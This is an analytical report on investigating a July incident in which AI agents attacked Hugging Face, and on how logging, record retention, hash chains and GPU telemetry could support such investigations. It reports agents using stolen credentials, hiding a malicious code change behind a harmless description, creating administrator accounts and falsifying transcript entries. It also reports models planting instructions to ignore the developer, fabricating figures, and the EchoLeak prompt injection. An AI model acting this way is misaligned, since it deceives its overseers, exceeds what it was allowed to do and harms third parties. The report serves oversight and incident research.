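With the larger set, METR changed some of its conclusions and learned facts it had missed during four days with the smaller set. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was the name of an agent, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as METR had thought. A later agent with a similar name had given work to hundreds of others. METR also discovered on this visit that agents had faked some of the tool results in their transcripts.

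### Testing whether the records were complete

METR then repeated its test on the larger set. It again picked 100 random messages from the board, leaving out pieces of files, and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the action that produced each one.

The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages. It traced six more to a particular agent but couldn't find the action, often because a reset had removed it or the transcript had ended before the agent sent the message. It found no source for the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

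These conclusions are reasonable, but with a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97% for the share of messages with an exact action and about 95% to almost 100% for the share with a known agent. "Well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone can justify.

The test also covered only agents that wrote on the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using that board would have been missing from both the messages and the transcripts, and the test could not have revealed this. METR's searches suggested that only a small share of communication happened elsewhere.

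Still, the test is useful, and other investigators who have two records from separate systems could repeat it by taking a random sample of events from one record and looking for them in the other. With only the transcripts, METR would have had no good way to tell whether it had seen 30% of the activity or 90%.

The search would have been much easier if the store had recorded which run wrote each message. Until early July, OpenAI gave many runs the same credential for the store, so even a complete login record would not have distinguished between them. With a separate credential for each run, an investigator could look up which run wrote a message instead of searching more than a thousand long transcripts.

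### The cost of reading

Reading the transcripts was far harder than storing them. METR says most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million tokens, as in the earlier example, 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens. That text would take up 26 GB and cost about 50 cents a month to store. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 180 years to finish it.

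The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using free API credits from OpenAI that METR values at about $400,000. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for work on the message board and for reading many transcripts more than once. METR's final analysis included twelve complete passes through the transcripts, each to find a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans.

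Speed was also a problem. OpenAI at first let METR process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. Twelve passes over 6.5 billion tokens would take more than 32 hours at the first limit and a little over three hours at the second. An outside investigator without the developer's help might not finish this work in a few days, even with enough money.

METR found the AI analysts often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans produced ten results, of which only three to six were genuine.

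The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive.

Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of an analyst lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. The investigators checked what they could, but the analysts produced well over a thousand pages of reports, and the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context.

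Despite these problems, METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. The results seem most reliable where a simple check was possible, such as matching a message to the action that produced it, and least reliable where an analyst had to judge an agent's motives.

### Incidents that OpenAI found later

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (Mediafax) gives dates for two of the incidents, which show how long a problem can go unnoticed when nobody outside the company has complained.

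In the first incident, on 15 May, an internal model looking for revenue figures used access keys it had found in public code repositories. It failed to get the figures and made them up. OpenAI discovered this ten days later.

The second took 22 days to discover, from 18 July to 9 August. Agents write summaries for themselves so that they can continue long tasks, and an unreleased model had added unrelated instructions to 27 of these summaries. In one, it instructed the next instance of the model to ignore messages from the developer. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after two weeks, it would have lost the originals before it knew about the problem.

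A random 1% sample of runs would probably have missed all 27 summaries. Even logging every run would help only if the log included the summaries, because a record of just the user's request and the final answer would not have contained the added instructions.

Mediafax reports that OpenAI doesn't consider the six incidents a measure of how often its models misbehave. OpenAI did give a rate for one related problem, in which a model's summaries included instructions to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour. This happened in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. To calculate such a rate, a developer also has to count the summaries without the problem, so it needs records of the runs that went well too.

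### What OpenAI is changing

OpenAI plans to collect a common set of security records across all its research environments. It lists three kinds of basic monitoring data and is adding sensors on individual machines. The table matches each kind with something from July that it could help detect.

| Record | What it covers | Example from July |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Accounts, permissions and the use of credentials | The 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and responders removed |
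| Network | Connections between machines and to the internet | Agents reaching outside websites through the software store |
| Control plane | Commands that create, change or delete computing resources | Six groups of containers that agents had started without permission |
| Host | Activity on each machine, such as a program gaining extra privileges | Agents taking control of the machine that their environment ran on |

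The most useful change is probably that the same basic records will exist everywhere. Before the incident, network restrictions differed between workloads, and OpenAI says it needed broader and more consistent visibility across its research systems. These records come from outside the agent's own software, so they may also help when a reset removes part of a transcript.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning, which had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs. The monitoring now covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations of frontier models, and OpenAI aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

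That claim is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. But METR's investigation did not cover it, and OpenAI made it after the incident, when the company already knew what to look for. It is unclear how much another alert would have helped, since OpenAI received one on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new rule on responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they are called about a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

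These plans are mainly for noticing trouble quickly. OpenAI's report doesn't specify how long the company will keep the new records, whether transcripts will include a time for every action, or whether the system will save an agent's recent activity before a reset.

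## Which summaries of a run would help an investigator?

A record of a few kilobytes per run would usually be enough to find the runs involved in an incident, as long as it lists the outside services the run contacted. It could show when a behaviour became more common during training only if someone was counting that behaviour at the time. To find out why an agent acted as it did, investigators also need the transcript and often the model itself.

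### What could have caused the incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and lists the information that would help investigators identify each.

System factors are developer choices that stay the same across uses. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt.

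Contextual factors, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent finds, are specific to one run. For example, a customer service agent might normally look up a customer's past orders but give only generic advice when the order system rejects further requests.

Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook an existing function, or build its own card form instead of using the payment company's safer one. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person.

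| Kind of cause | Information that helps identify it | What fits in a small record |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, list of changes in each version | Version numbers |
| Contextual factors | User's instructions, web pages and other outside information; each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Tool versions, counts and errors, but not the text |
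| Cognitive errors | The model's reasoning, responses and actions | Counts of actions, but not the reasoning |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions help an investigator identify all three kinds of cause, and so do basic details such as times and identifiers. The basic details take up very little space, while the reasoning accounts for most of a transcript's length.

One incident can have several kinds of cause. In 2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Public reports show that the scaffolding didn't filter out the malicious email or block the harmful output. They don't show whether the model treated the hidden instructions as the user's own request or identified them as malicious and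 complied anyway. To find out which, investigators would need the email, the prompts that the scaffolding built from it, and the model's reasoning.

The list of changes in each version also has to be complete. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial alone. If the list had included only the most important change, an investigator could have spent a long time testing the wrong explanation.

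### What METR asks for, and what a log can supply

METR published its own list in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. It also wants them to look for attempts to deceive people and for collusion between agents. To find the root cause, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

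The table compares the access METR asks for with what a log could contribute.

| What METR asks for | What a log can contribute |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | The transcripts, if the developer kept them, and the version of each environment |
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | The exact model version, settings and inputs, but not the weights |
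| Classifiers that search the training data, for example for similar incidents | The transcripts from training, if the developer kept them |
| Interviews with staff | The names of the people who launched the run or handled an alert |
| Ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | A list of the data used at each stage, but not the new training runs |

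Some of METR's questions are hypothetical, such as whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances. Even a perfect log records only what happened, so to answer these questions investigators have to put the model in new situations and observe what it does.

Interviews are also hard to replace, because they can reveal reasons that nobody wrote down. For example, unless OpenAI's on-call staff recorded why they let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, investigators can only ask them.

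OpenAI has since agreed to supply some of what is on METR's list, in agreements it signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. The assessors' access includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, according to OpenAI's description quoted in Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. That claim covers every internal run. The runs a monitor flagged aren't enough to establish it, because they don't show what the monitor missed. Apollo would also need to know how many runs there were, which ones the monitor covered, and what happened in at least a random sample of the runs it didn't flag.

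METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. A small record of every run would probably be most useful for the narrower investigation.

### A sample record

The record below is an illustration with invented values, not an existing standard. It describes the ten-minute run from the first section, in which an agent repaired a failing test and downloaded a package from an outside server.

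| Field | Value for this run |
|---|---|
| Run and parent run | Run 7f3a, which evaluation job 52c1 launched |
| Owner | Evaluations team, user 1184 |
| Purpose | Coding evaluation, set of repair tasks |
| Versions | The exact model version and fingerprints of the agent's code, system prompt and working environment |
| Start, end and reason for ending | 14:02:07 to 14:11:52, task finished |
| Resources | 61,000 tokens, six minutes of processor time |
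| Outside addresses | One: packages.example.org, first contact at 14:06:41, 2.3 MB received |
| Counts by tool | 14 model calls, 11 commands |
| Errors and resets | One failed connection, no resets |
| Safeguards and monitor flags | Network filter off, monitor version 3.2 on, no flags |
| Full detail | Location of the transcript and the date of its deletion |

A fingerprint here is a 32-byte code computed from a file's contents. Changing the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint, so investigators can use it to check whether they have the right version.

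The launch software can fill in nearly all of these fields automatically, but a person has to enter the purpose, and people in a hurry will type "test". A short list of choices with a link to the project's page would probably work better than an empty text box. The launch software should also create the record before the program starts and update it every few minutes, so that a crashed run still leaves a record.

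The owner and version fields could connect a run to records that other people keep. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposes linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which list each system's purpose, techniques and responsible parties. The run record would add details of one specific use to the register's general description of the system.

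The record of a training run needs more fields. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on environments, which are simulated tasks with a program that scores each attempt. The sample record divides the run into 20 equal stages to keep the record small.

| Additional field for training | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Fingerprints of up to 16 datasets | 512 bytes |
| Environment versions | Fingerprints of up to 16 environments | 512 bytes |
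| Reward statistics | Average, lowest and highest reward in each stage | 240 bytes |
| Checkpoints | Fingerprint of one checkpoint per stage | 640 bytes |
| Behaviour counts | Counts of six behaviours in each stage, with the number of attempts examined | 560 bytes |

These total about 2.5 KB, which leaves 1.5 KB of a 4 KB record for the fields that every run has. A million such records would take up 4 GB and would fit on an ordinary laptop.

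Full logs are far larger than summaries. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company was trying to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs". A computer that reads a gigabyte per second would go through a million summary records (4 GB) in four seconds, but would need more than 11 days for one petabyte.

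### Which runs contacted a given service?

Suppose a company reports a break-in and asks an AI lab which of its runs contacted the company's servers in July. The lab can search the address field of every record from that month and list the matching runs with their owners, times and model versions. This search doesn't depend on what an agent wrote about its actions. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack relied on such text and missed most of the relevant activity.

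The recorder should store names such as "huggingface.co" along with the servers' numerical addresses, because unrelated websites can share an address and a service can change its address.

A more serious problem is that a run can contact thousands of addresses, which won't fit in a small record. If the recorder stopped adding addresses at a limit, as Darshan does with files, an agent could fill the list with harmless addresses before contacting the one that mattered.

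A Bloom filter, a standard way to store a set of items in a fixed space, avoids this. The recorder starts with 4,096 bits (512 bytes), all set to 0. For each address the run contacts, the recorder uses seven fixed formulas to convert the address into seven positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an address later, a program calculates the same seven positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the recorder logged no contact with that address. If all seven are 1, the run probably contacted it, although other addresses may have set the same bits.

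The probability of a false match is about (1 − e^(−7n/4096))^7, where n is the number of addresses in the filter. This is less than one in a billion for 20 addresses and about 0.7% for 400. Even if each of a million runs had contacted 400 addresses, a search would return only about 7,300 wrong runs along with all the right ones. Staff could rule out most of the wrong ones by checking each run's time and purpose, or the full network logs if they still exist.

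Investigators can use the filter to confirm that a run contacted an address they already suspect, but not to list all the addresses it contacted. The record should therefore also include the total number of addresses and, say, the ten that received the most data from the run.

The answer also depends on where the recorder sits. In July, a recorder on each agent's machine would have listed only OpenAI's internal software store, because the agents reached outside websites through it. The store itself has to log which run made each outside request and pass this on to the run's record.

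### When did a behaviour become more common during training?

Suppose a laboratory discovers that its new model often tries to get into systems unrelated to its task. During training, a monitor examined 10,000 task attempts in each of the 20 stages and counted instances of this behaviour. The table shows four of the stages, again with invented figures.

| Stage | Attempts with the behaviour | Share | Average reward |
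|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 0.14% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.17% | 0.42 |
| 9 | 96 | 0.96% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 240 | 2.40% | 0.61 |

The behaviour became more than five times as common in stage 9, which is far too large a jump to be chance. If the record also shows that the team introduced a new version of one environment in that stage, investigators should look at that environment first. The timing alone doesn't prove that the new version caused the increase, so they would still have to read some attempts from stage 9 to see whether the scoring program had rewarded the behaviour.

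Counts like these can mislead. If the team updated the monitor between stages 8 and 9, the new version may have been better at detecting the behaviour, so the record should include the monitor's version at each stage. It should also include the number of attempts examined, since 96 cases in 60,000 attempts would be no increase in the rate.

Without the count, an investigator would have only hints. The average reward jumped in stage 9 too, but rewards also rise when a model learns a legitimate skill.

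The laboratory could then reconstruct the history in two ways. It could run a classifier over the stored transcripts, as OpenAI did when it searched millions of past runs. Or, if it had kept the checkpoints, it could give each one the same tasks and measure how often the behaviour occurred. If the behaviour only became more common over time, the laboratory could locate the change among 20 checkpoints in about five tests by starting with the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. Testing checkpoints doesn't require old transcripts, but a model may behave differently in the new tests than it did in training.

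The choice of behaviours to count therefore matters, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 is a sensible place to start. According to The Decoder, it documents 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents broke out of restricted environments, gained extra privileges, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. After the events of July, a developer would probably add unauthorised messages between agents and agents' use of credentials they weren't given. Counting these won't reveal behaviours that nobody has thought of, so the developer still needs to keep some transcripts from every stage.

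### Why did the agent act as it did?

An investigator can't tell from a summary record why a model acted as it did, because runs with very different explanations can have identical records. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot would have opened the same email and sent out the same information whether it had misunderstood the hidden instructions or knowingly complied with them, so the counts, times and addresses in the record would have been the same.

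The transcript is much more useful, but it may not be conclusive either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its answer. If Copilot's transcript contained the words "the user wants me to send this", that would be good evidence of a misunderstanding but not proof.

Investigators can test the explanation by running the model again with one detail changed. For example, they could show it the malicious email 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a clear label saying the text came from an outsider. If it leaked the information 60 times without the label and only twice with it, confusion about the source would be the likely cause. If the label made no difference, the model was probably willing to follow instructions from anyone. This experiment needs the model's weights and the exact original inputs. The summary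 record can identify the model version and show where the inputs are, but someone has to have kept the weights and inputs themselves.

### How long to keep each record

A laboratory can't know in advance which runs will matter, so a sensible approach is to keep summaries for many years and full detail for a few months, and to stop deleting the detail when an alarm goes off or a person asks. ARGUS already stores GPU data at two levels in a similar way. The table gives the cost for a laboratory with a million long agent runs a month, using the earlier figures of 20 MB per transcript and $20 per terabyte per month.

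| Record | Retention period | Amount stored | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary records | 10 years | 480 GB | About $10 |
| All transcripts | 90 days | 60 TB | $1,200 |
| Frozen transcripts, 10,000 new ones a month | 2 years | 4.8 TB | $96 |

Anthropic had a policy of this kind in 2025, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The weakness of such a policy is that the text is deleted if nobody notices a violation within 30 days. The Hugging Face incident showed that relevant records can be much older than that.

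Developers can also decide in advance to keep some detail longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests doing this for agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account, or view content related to weapons. This would preserve the records of a serious incident that sets off no alarm, but only if it happens in a setting the developer already considers dangerous.

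Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stores none of their text. For those customers' runs, a summary could be the only evidence, if the agreement allows the company to keep one.

Freezing has to cover more than the run that set off the alarm. Investigators of the July attack, for example, would have needed:

- the run itself, the run that launched it and any sub-agents
- other runs that used the same credentials or contacted the same addresses around that time
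- files and messages that the agents left outside their own environments
- the saved state of the environment
- the weights of the exact model version, which the developer might otherwise delete when it retires the model.

The summary records let investigators find the related runs quickly. It is better to freeze too much at first, since 1,200 long transcripts take up only 24 GB and staff can release the irrelevant ones later. Privacy is the main reason not to leave transcripts frozen indefinitely. A laboratory could let any responder start a freeze but require a second person to end it.

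The order to preserve logs also has to reach every company that holds part of the record. Suppose an agent's operator keeps its logs for 90 days and the model provider keeps its own for 30 days. If a victim complains on day 45, the operator can still preserve the list of commands, but the provider may have already deleted the model's reasoning.

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who point out that aircraft operators must by law preserve wreckage and records for US accident investigators. A plane crash is obvious, but a laboratory may not notice an incident for weeks, so it needs a default retention period long enough for someone to discover the problem.

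### Summaries written by a model

A language model could read each transcript and add a short description to the record, such as "fixed the test after installing a package from an outside server". Investigators could then search for behaviour that nobody had thought to count. A description of 500 characters would fit in the same few kilobytes if the record had fewer other fields.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, is an early example of summarising on this scale. It uses a model to summarise conversations and then groups similar ones, so staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. This is a good way to find common patterns, but an investigator is usually looking for an exception, which a description of a whole group can easily leave out.

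Having a model read every transcript would cost much more than storing the transcripts. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading a run of 5 million tokens would cost $5, and reading a million such runs would cost $5 million. Storing their text costs about $400 a month. But a laboratory that already has a monitor reading every transcript could have it write a description at the same time for little extra money.

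Accuracy is the greater concern, because the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation were so unreliable. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters the main problem was that the analysis was "very credulous" (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

A summarising model that believes an agent's claims too readily is especially harmful when its summaries are kept permanently. If an agent justifies a break-in as an authorised security test and the model repeats this, the record will contain a false explanation in neutral language. An agent or a malicious web page could also plant text telling the model to describe the run as routine. The agent shouldn't write its own summary, since OpenAI's models have sometimes used their own summaries to help hide mistakes.

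Small error rates also matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 runs in a million involve an attack, and the model's descriptions identify 90 of them but wrongly report an attack in 1% of the other runs. A search would return about 10,090 runs, fewer than 1% of them real attacks. Checking those transcripts is still far less work than reading a million, but it is possible only if they are available.

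A laboratory should store a model's description of a run separately from the counts and times that ordinary software recorded. It should note which model wrote the description, what instructions the model was given, and which passages of the transcript it relied on. If the model reports no problem, the laboratory still shouldn't delete the transcript early, because a better model may interpret it differently a month later.

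## Can the log be trusted and checked against what ran?

A log can mislead an investigator if records are missing, were changed later, or were false when written. An operator can make later changes easy to detect with very little overhead. Missing and false records are harder to find, because someone has to compare the log with independent evidence, such as the electricity a GPU used or a repeat of the same computation.

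The records of the Hugging Face break-in had, or may have had, all three problems. OpenAI's transcripts never included a time for each action. METR looked for signs that agents had edited or deleted messages on their message board, and found attempts but no sign that any succeeded. It considers major changes unlikely but couldn't rule them out, because agents had administrator access to the machines running the software store by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages.

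METR also found that agents had clearly falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it evaluated, or about 7%. These falsifications were all small tests that were obvious to a reader. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since METR's automatic search missed some cases. METR also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, though a successful attempt might leave no evidence.

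OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Both could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received, but METR guesses that a model grading these runs would have read the same kind of transcript. Comparing the transcripts with the graders' and monitors' logs for the 96 cases would settle the question.

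According to both reports, the models discussed these attempts openly in their chain of thought. METR adds that the agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, which is probably why investigators could recognise many of the false entries. Future models may discuss such attempts less openly.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

The simplest protection is to run the recorder where the program it records can't change or stop it, under a separate account at least and preferably on a separate machine. The program can send entries to the recorder but has no permission to edit them. If entries leave the agent's machine within a second, an agent that takes over the machine at 15:00 can falsify later entries but can't change those already sent.

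The entries should go to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, including deletion, until their retention period ends. This protects well against accidents and intruders with ordinary permissions. It may not stop an administrator who can change the storage rules, and agents in July created administrator accounts for themselves. Different people and accounts should therefore control the log and the research cluster.

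A hash chain makes changes to the log detectable even if someone gets past both protections. For each new entry, the recorder computes a hash, the same kind of code as the fingerprints in the previous section, from the entry and the previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on the whole log up to that point.

Suppose a recorder logs how many outside connections a run makes each hour and gives each entry a code. To compute the code, it uses a toy hash that adds the new number to the previous code, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, it uses 0 as the previous code. If the run makes 4 connections in the first hour, the first code is 37 × (0 + 4) = 148. If it makes 9 in the second hour, 37 × (148 + 9) = 5,809, so the second code is 809.

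| Entry | Accurate log | Someone later changes entry 2 from 9 to 1 and recomputes the codes | Entry 1 was false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 connections, code 148 | 4 connections, code 148 | 1 connection, code 037 |
| 2 | 9 connections, code 809 | 1 connection, code 513 | 9 connections, code 702 |
| 3 | 6 connections, code 155 | 6 connections, code 203 | 6 connections, code 196 |

If someone changes the 9 to a 1 and leaves the codes alone, the second code no longer matches its entry. A more careful intruder could recompute all the later codes, as in the third column. The final code would then be 203, and anyone who had received the original code of 155 could tell that the log had changed, so the operator has to send the latest code regularly to someone outside its control. If the intruder can replace every copy, nobody can use the chain to detect the change.

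In the last column, the run made four connections in the first hour but the recorder wrote down one. All three codes are correct for what it wrote, and the final code was 196 from the start, so the chain can't reveal the false entry. It also can't reveal an event that the recorder never wrote down. If the recorder writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, there would at least be a visible gap if it stopped.

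The toy hash has only 1,000 possible codes, so an intruder could easily find a different entry with the same code. A real hash such as SHA-256 produces a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that matches it. Sending one such code to an outside party every hour would add up to about 280 kilobytes a year. If OpenAI had done this for the software store's log, METR could have verified the entries up to the last code sent before the agents took control.

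A laboratory can use a hash chain and still delete transcripts on schedule. The chain only needs to contain each transcript's hash, so it remains valid after the text is deleted. If another company kept a copy of the text, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that the copy was genuine.

### Checking the log against the hardware

An operator that wants to hide a training run can leave it out of the log. But the run still uses electricity, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as running inference on it. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from physical measurements of the GPU.

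In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings once a second that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models and about 117 GPU-hours in total, and included training, inference and other work such as scientific simulations. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were deliberately disguised.

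Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, correctly labelled 98.2% of short stretches of readings, mostly 30 seconds long, from runs it had not learned from. It wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. When they tested it on training disguised in new ways, designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, it detected only 43% to 87% of the training.

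The readings don't reveal the model's weights or data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU. But their value as evidence depends on who collects them. If a cloud company reads them from GPUs it rents to a customer, they are independent of the customer's log. If the owner of the GPUs reports them to a regulator, the owner's software could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

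Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables to avoid relying on the operator's software. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It detected the hardest type of disguised training 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time with an additional test. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

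Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the detector no examples of training workloads. The operator first declares what the GPU will do, and the detector learns the normal pattern of that work and flags anything different. Kimpson recorded 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours on one GPU, with a model of 168 million parameters. The permitted work was inference and idling.

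The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was generating text and 0.1% of idle windows. When run as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm if three of five consecutive windows look wrong, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

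This method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of those recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so the mistake was easy to notice. A much worse mistake occurred when Kimpson trained the monitor only on text generation but set the alarm limit using both text generation and idling. The unfamiliar idle periods pushed the limit so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

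An inspector can catch that mistake by occasionally running known training. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17% of it. But the monitor can also fail silently if the recordings of permitted work contain training, and Kimpson found that this test doesn't always reveal that failure.

### From one GPU to a cluster

These experiments are too small to show how well the methods would work on a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs together, and the other two studies used a single GPU. Kimpson's model is about 1/400 the size of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier storage example. A real inference service handles requests of very different lengths, changes its software often and may run several models at once. Any of these could make permitted work look unfamiliar.

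False alarms are the most obvious difficulty. One alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one GPU, but the same rate on 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. This estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The 95% confidence interval for 10,000 GPUs runs from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour. Combining readings from GPUs that work together would probably help. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, but they tested only small groups.

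In an incident investigation, these measurements are mainly useful for finding training runs missing from the log. If the log lists no training between midnight and 06:00 but the GPUs' power use looks like training throughout, someone should explain the difference. The measurements would have been much less useful in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inference as part of an approved evaluation, so the type of work would have matched the log.

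Chips could eventually provide more detailed evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report how much computing a training run used, what data it used and how it trained the model, without revealing trade secrets. This hardware would record the run outside the operator's ordinary software. But the report, based on a 2024 workshop, treats much of this as a research problem. The owner has physical access to the chip, so the hardware would have to resist skilled attackers, possibly including governments.

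### Why a repeated run gives slightly different numbers

A more direct check is to repeat part of the computation and compare the results. But two GPUs can run the same model on the same text and get slightly different numbers even when neither is faulty.

Because computers round, the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the GPU model, the software version and the number of GPUs sharing the work.

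Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) explain in *TOPLOC* that such differences can grow over the many calculations in a language model. A tiny change can lead the model to choose a different word, which can change everything it writes afterwards. An ordinary hash doesn't work for comparing the results, because a difference in the last digit produces a completely different code.

Exact repetition is possible if the operations and their inputs stay the same. *TapeSAC* (2026), a paper about saving GPU memory during training, tested this on two kinds of building block from the large model Qwen3.5-397B. The recomputed outputs matched the originals bit for bit, as did the values used to update the weights. Across configurations, however, the loss on the first training step could differ in its last digit. *TapeSAC* notes that PyTorch's own configurations differ by the same amount. An operator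 that wants exact replay therefore has to record the full software and hardware configuration, and the checker has to reproduce it. Allowing for small differences will usually be easier.

### Repeating part of a training run

The idea of checking training this way is several years old. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a snapshot, or a hash, of the part of the model in their memory, and lists a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit as earlier work. An inspector would then compare these snapshots with the laboratory's training transcript, a record of the data, settings and code that it says produced the model. (Unlike an agent's transcript, this is a record of how the model learned.)

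The hard part is showing that no other plausible training history could have led to the same weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Choi and colleagues among the earlier researchers on this problem. One method is to repeat some segments of the run. Another is to test whether the model has memorized the data that the transcript lists just before a checkpoint. At that checkpoint, the model should usually predict this data better than it did before training on it.

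*SciCheck* (2026) describes a practical way to repeat segments. The researcher training the model saves a checkpoint at the start of each segment, a list of the data used in it, and the weights at its end. The checkpoint must include the optimizer's internal state, since the next update depends on it. The researcher uses a Merkle tree to combine the hashes of many checkpoints into a single hash, and records that hash on a shared ledger.

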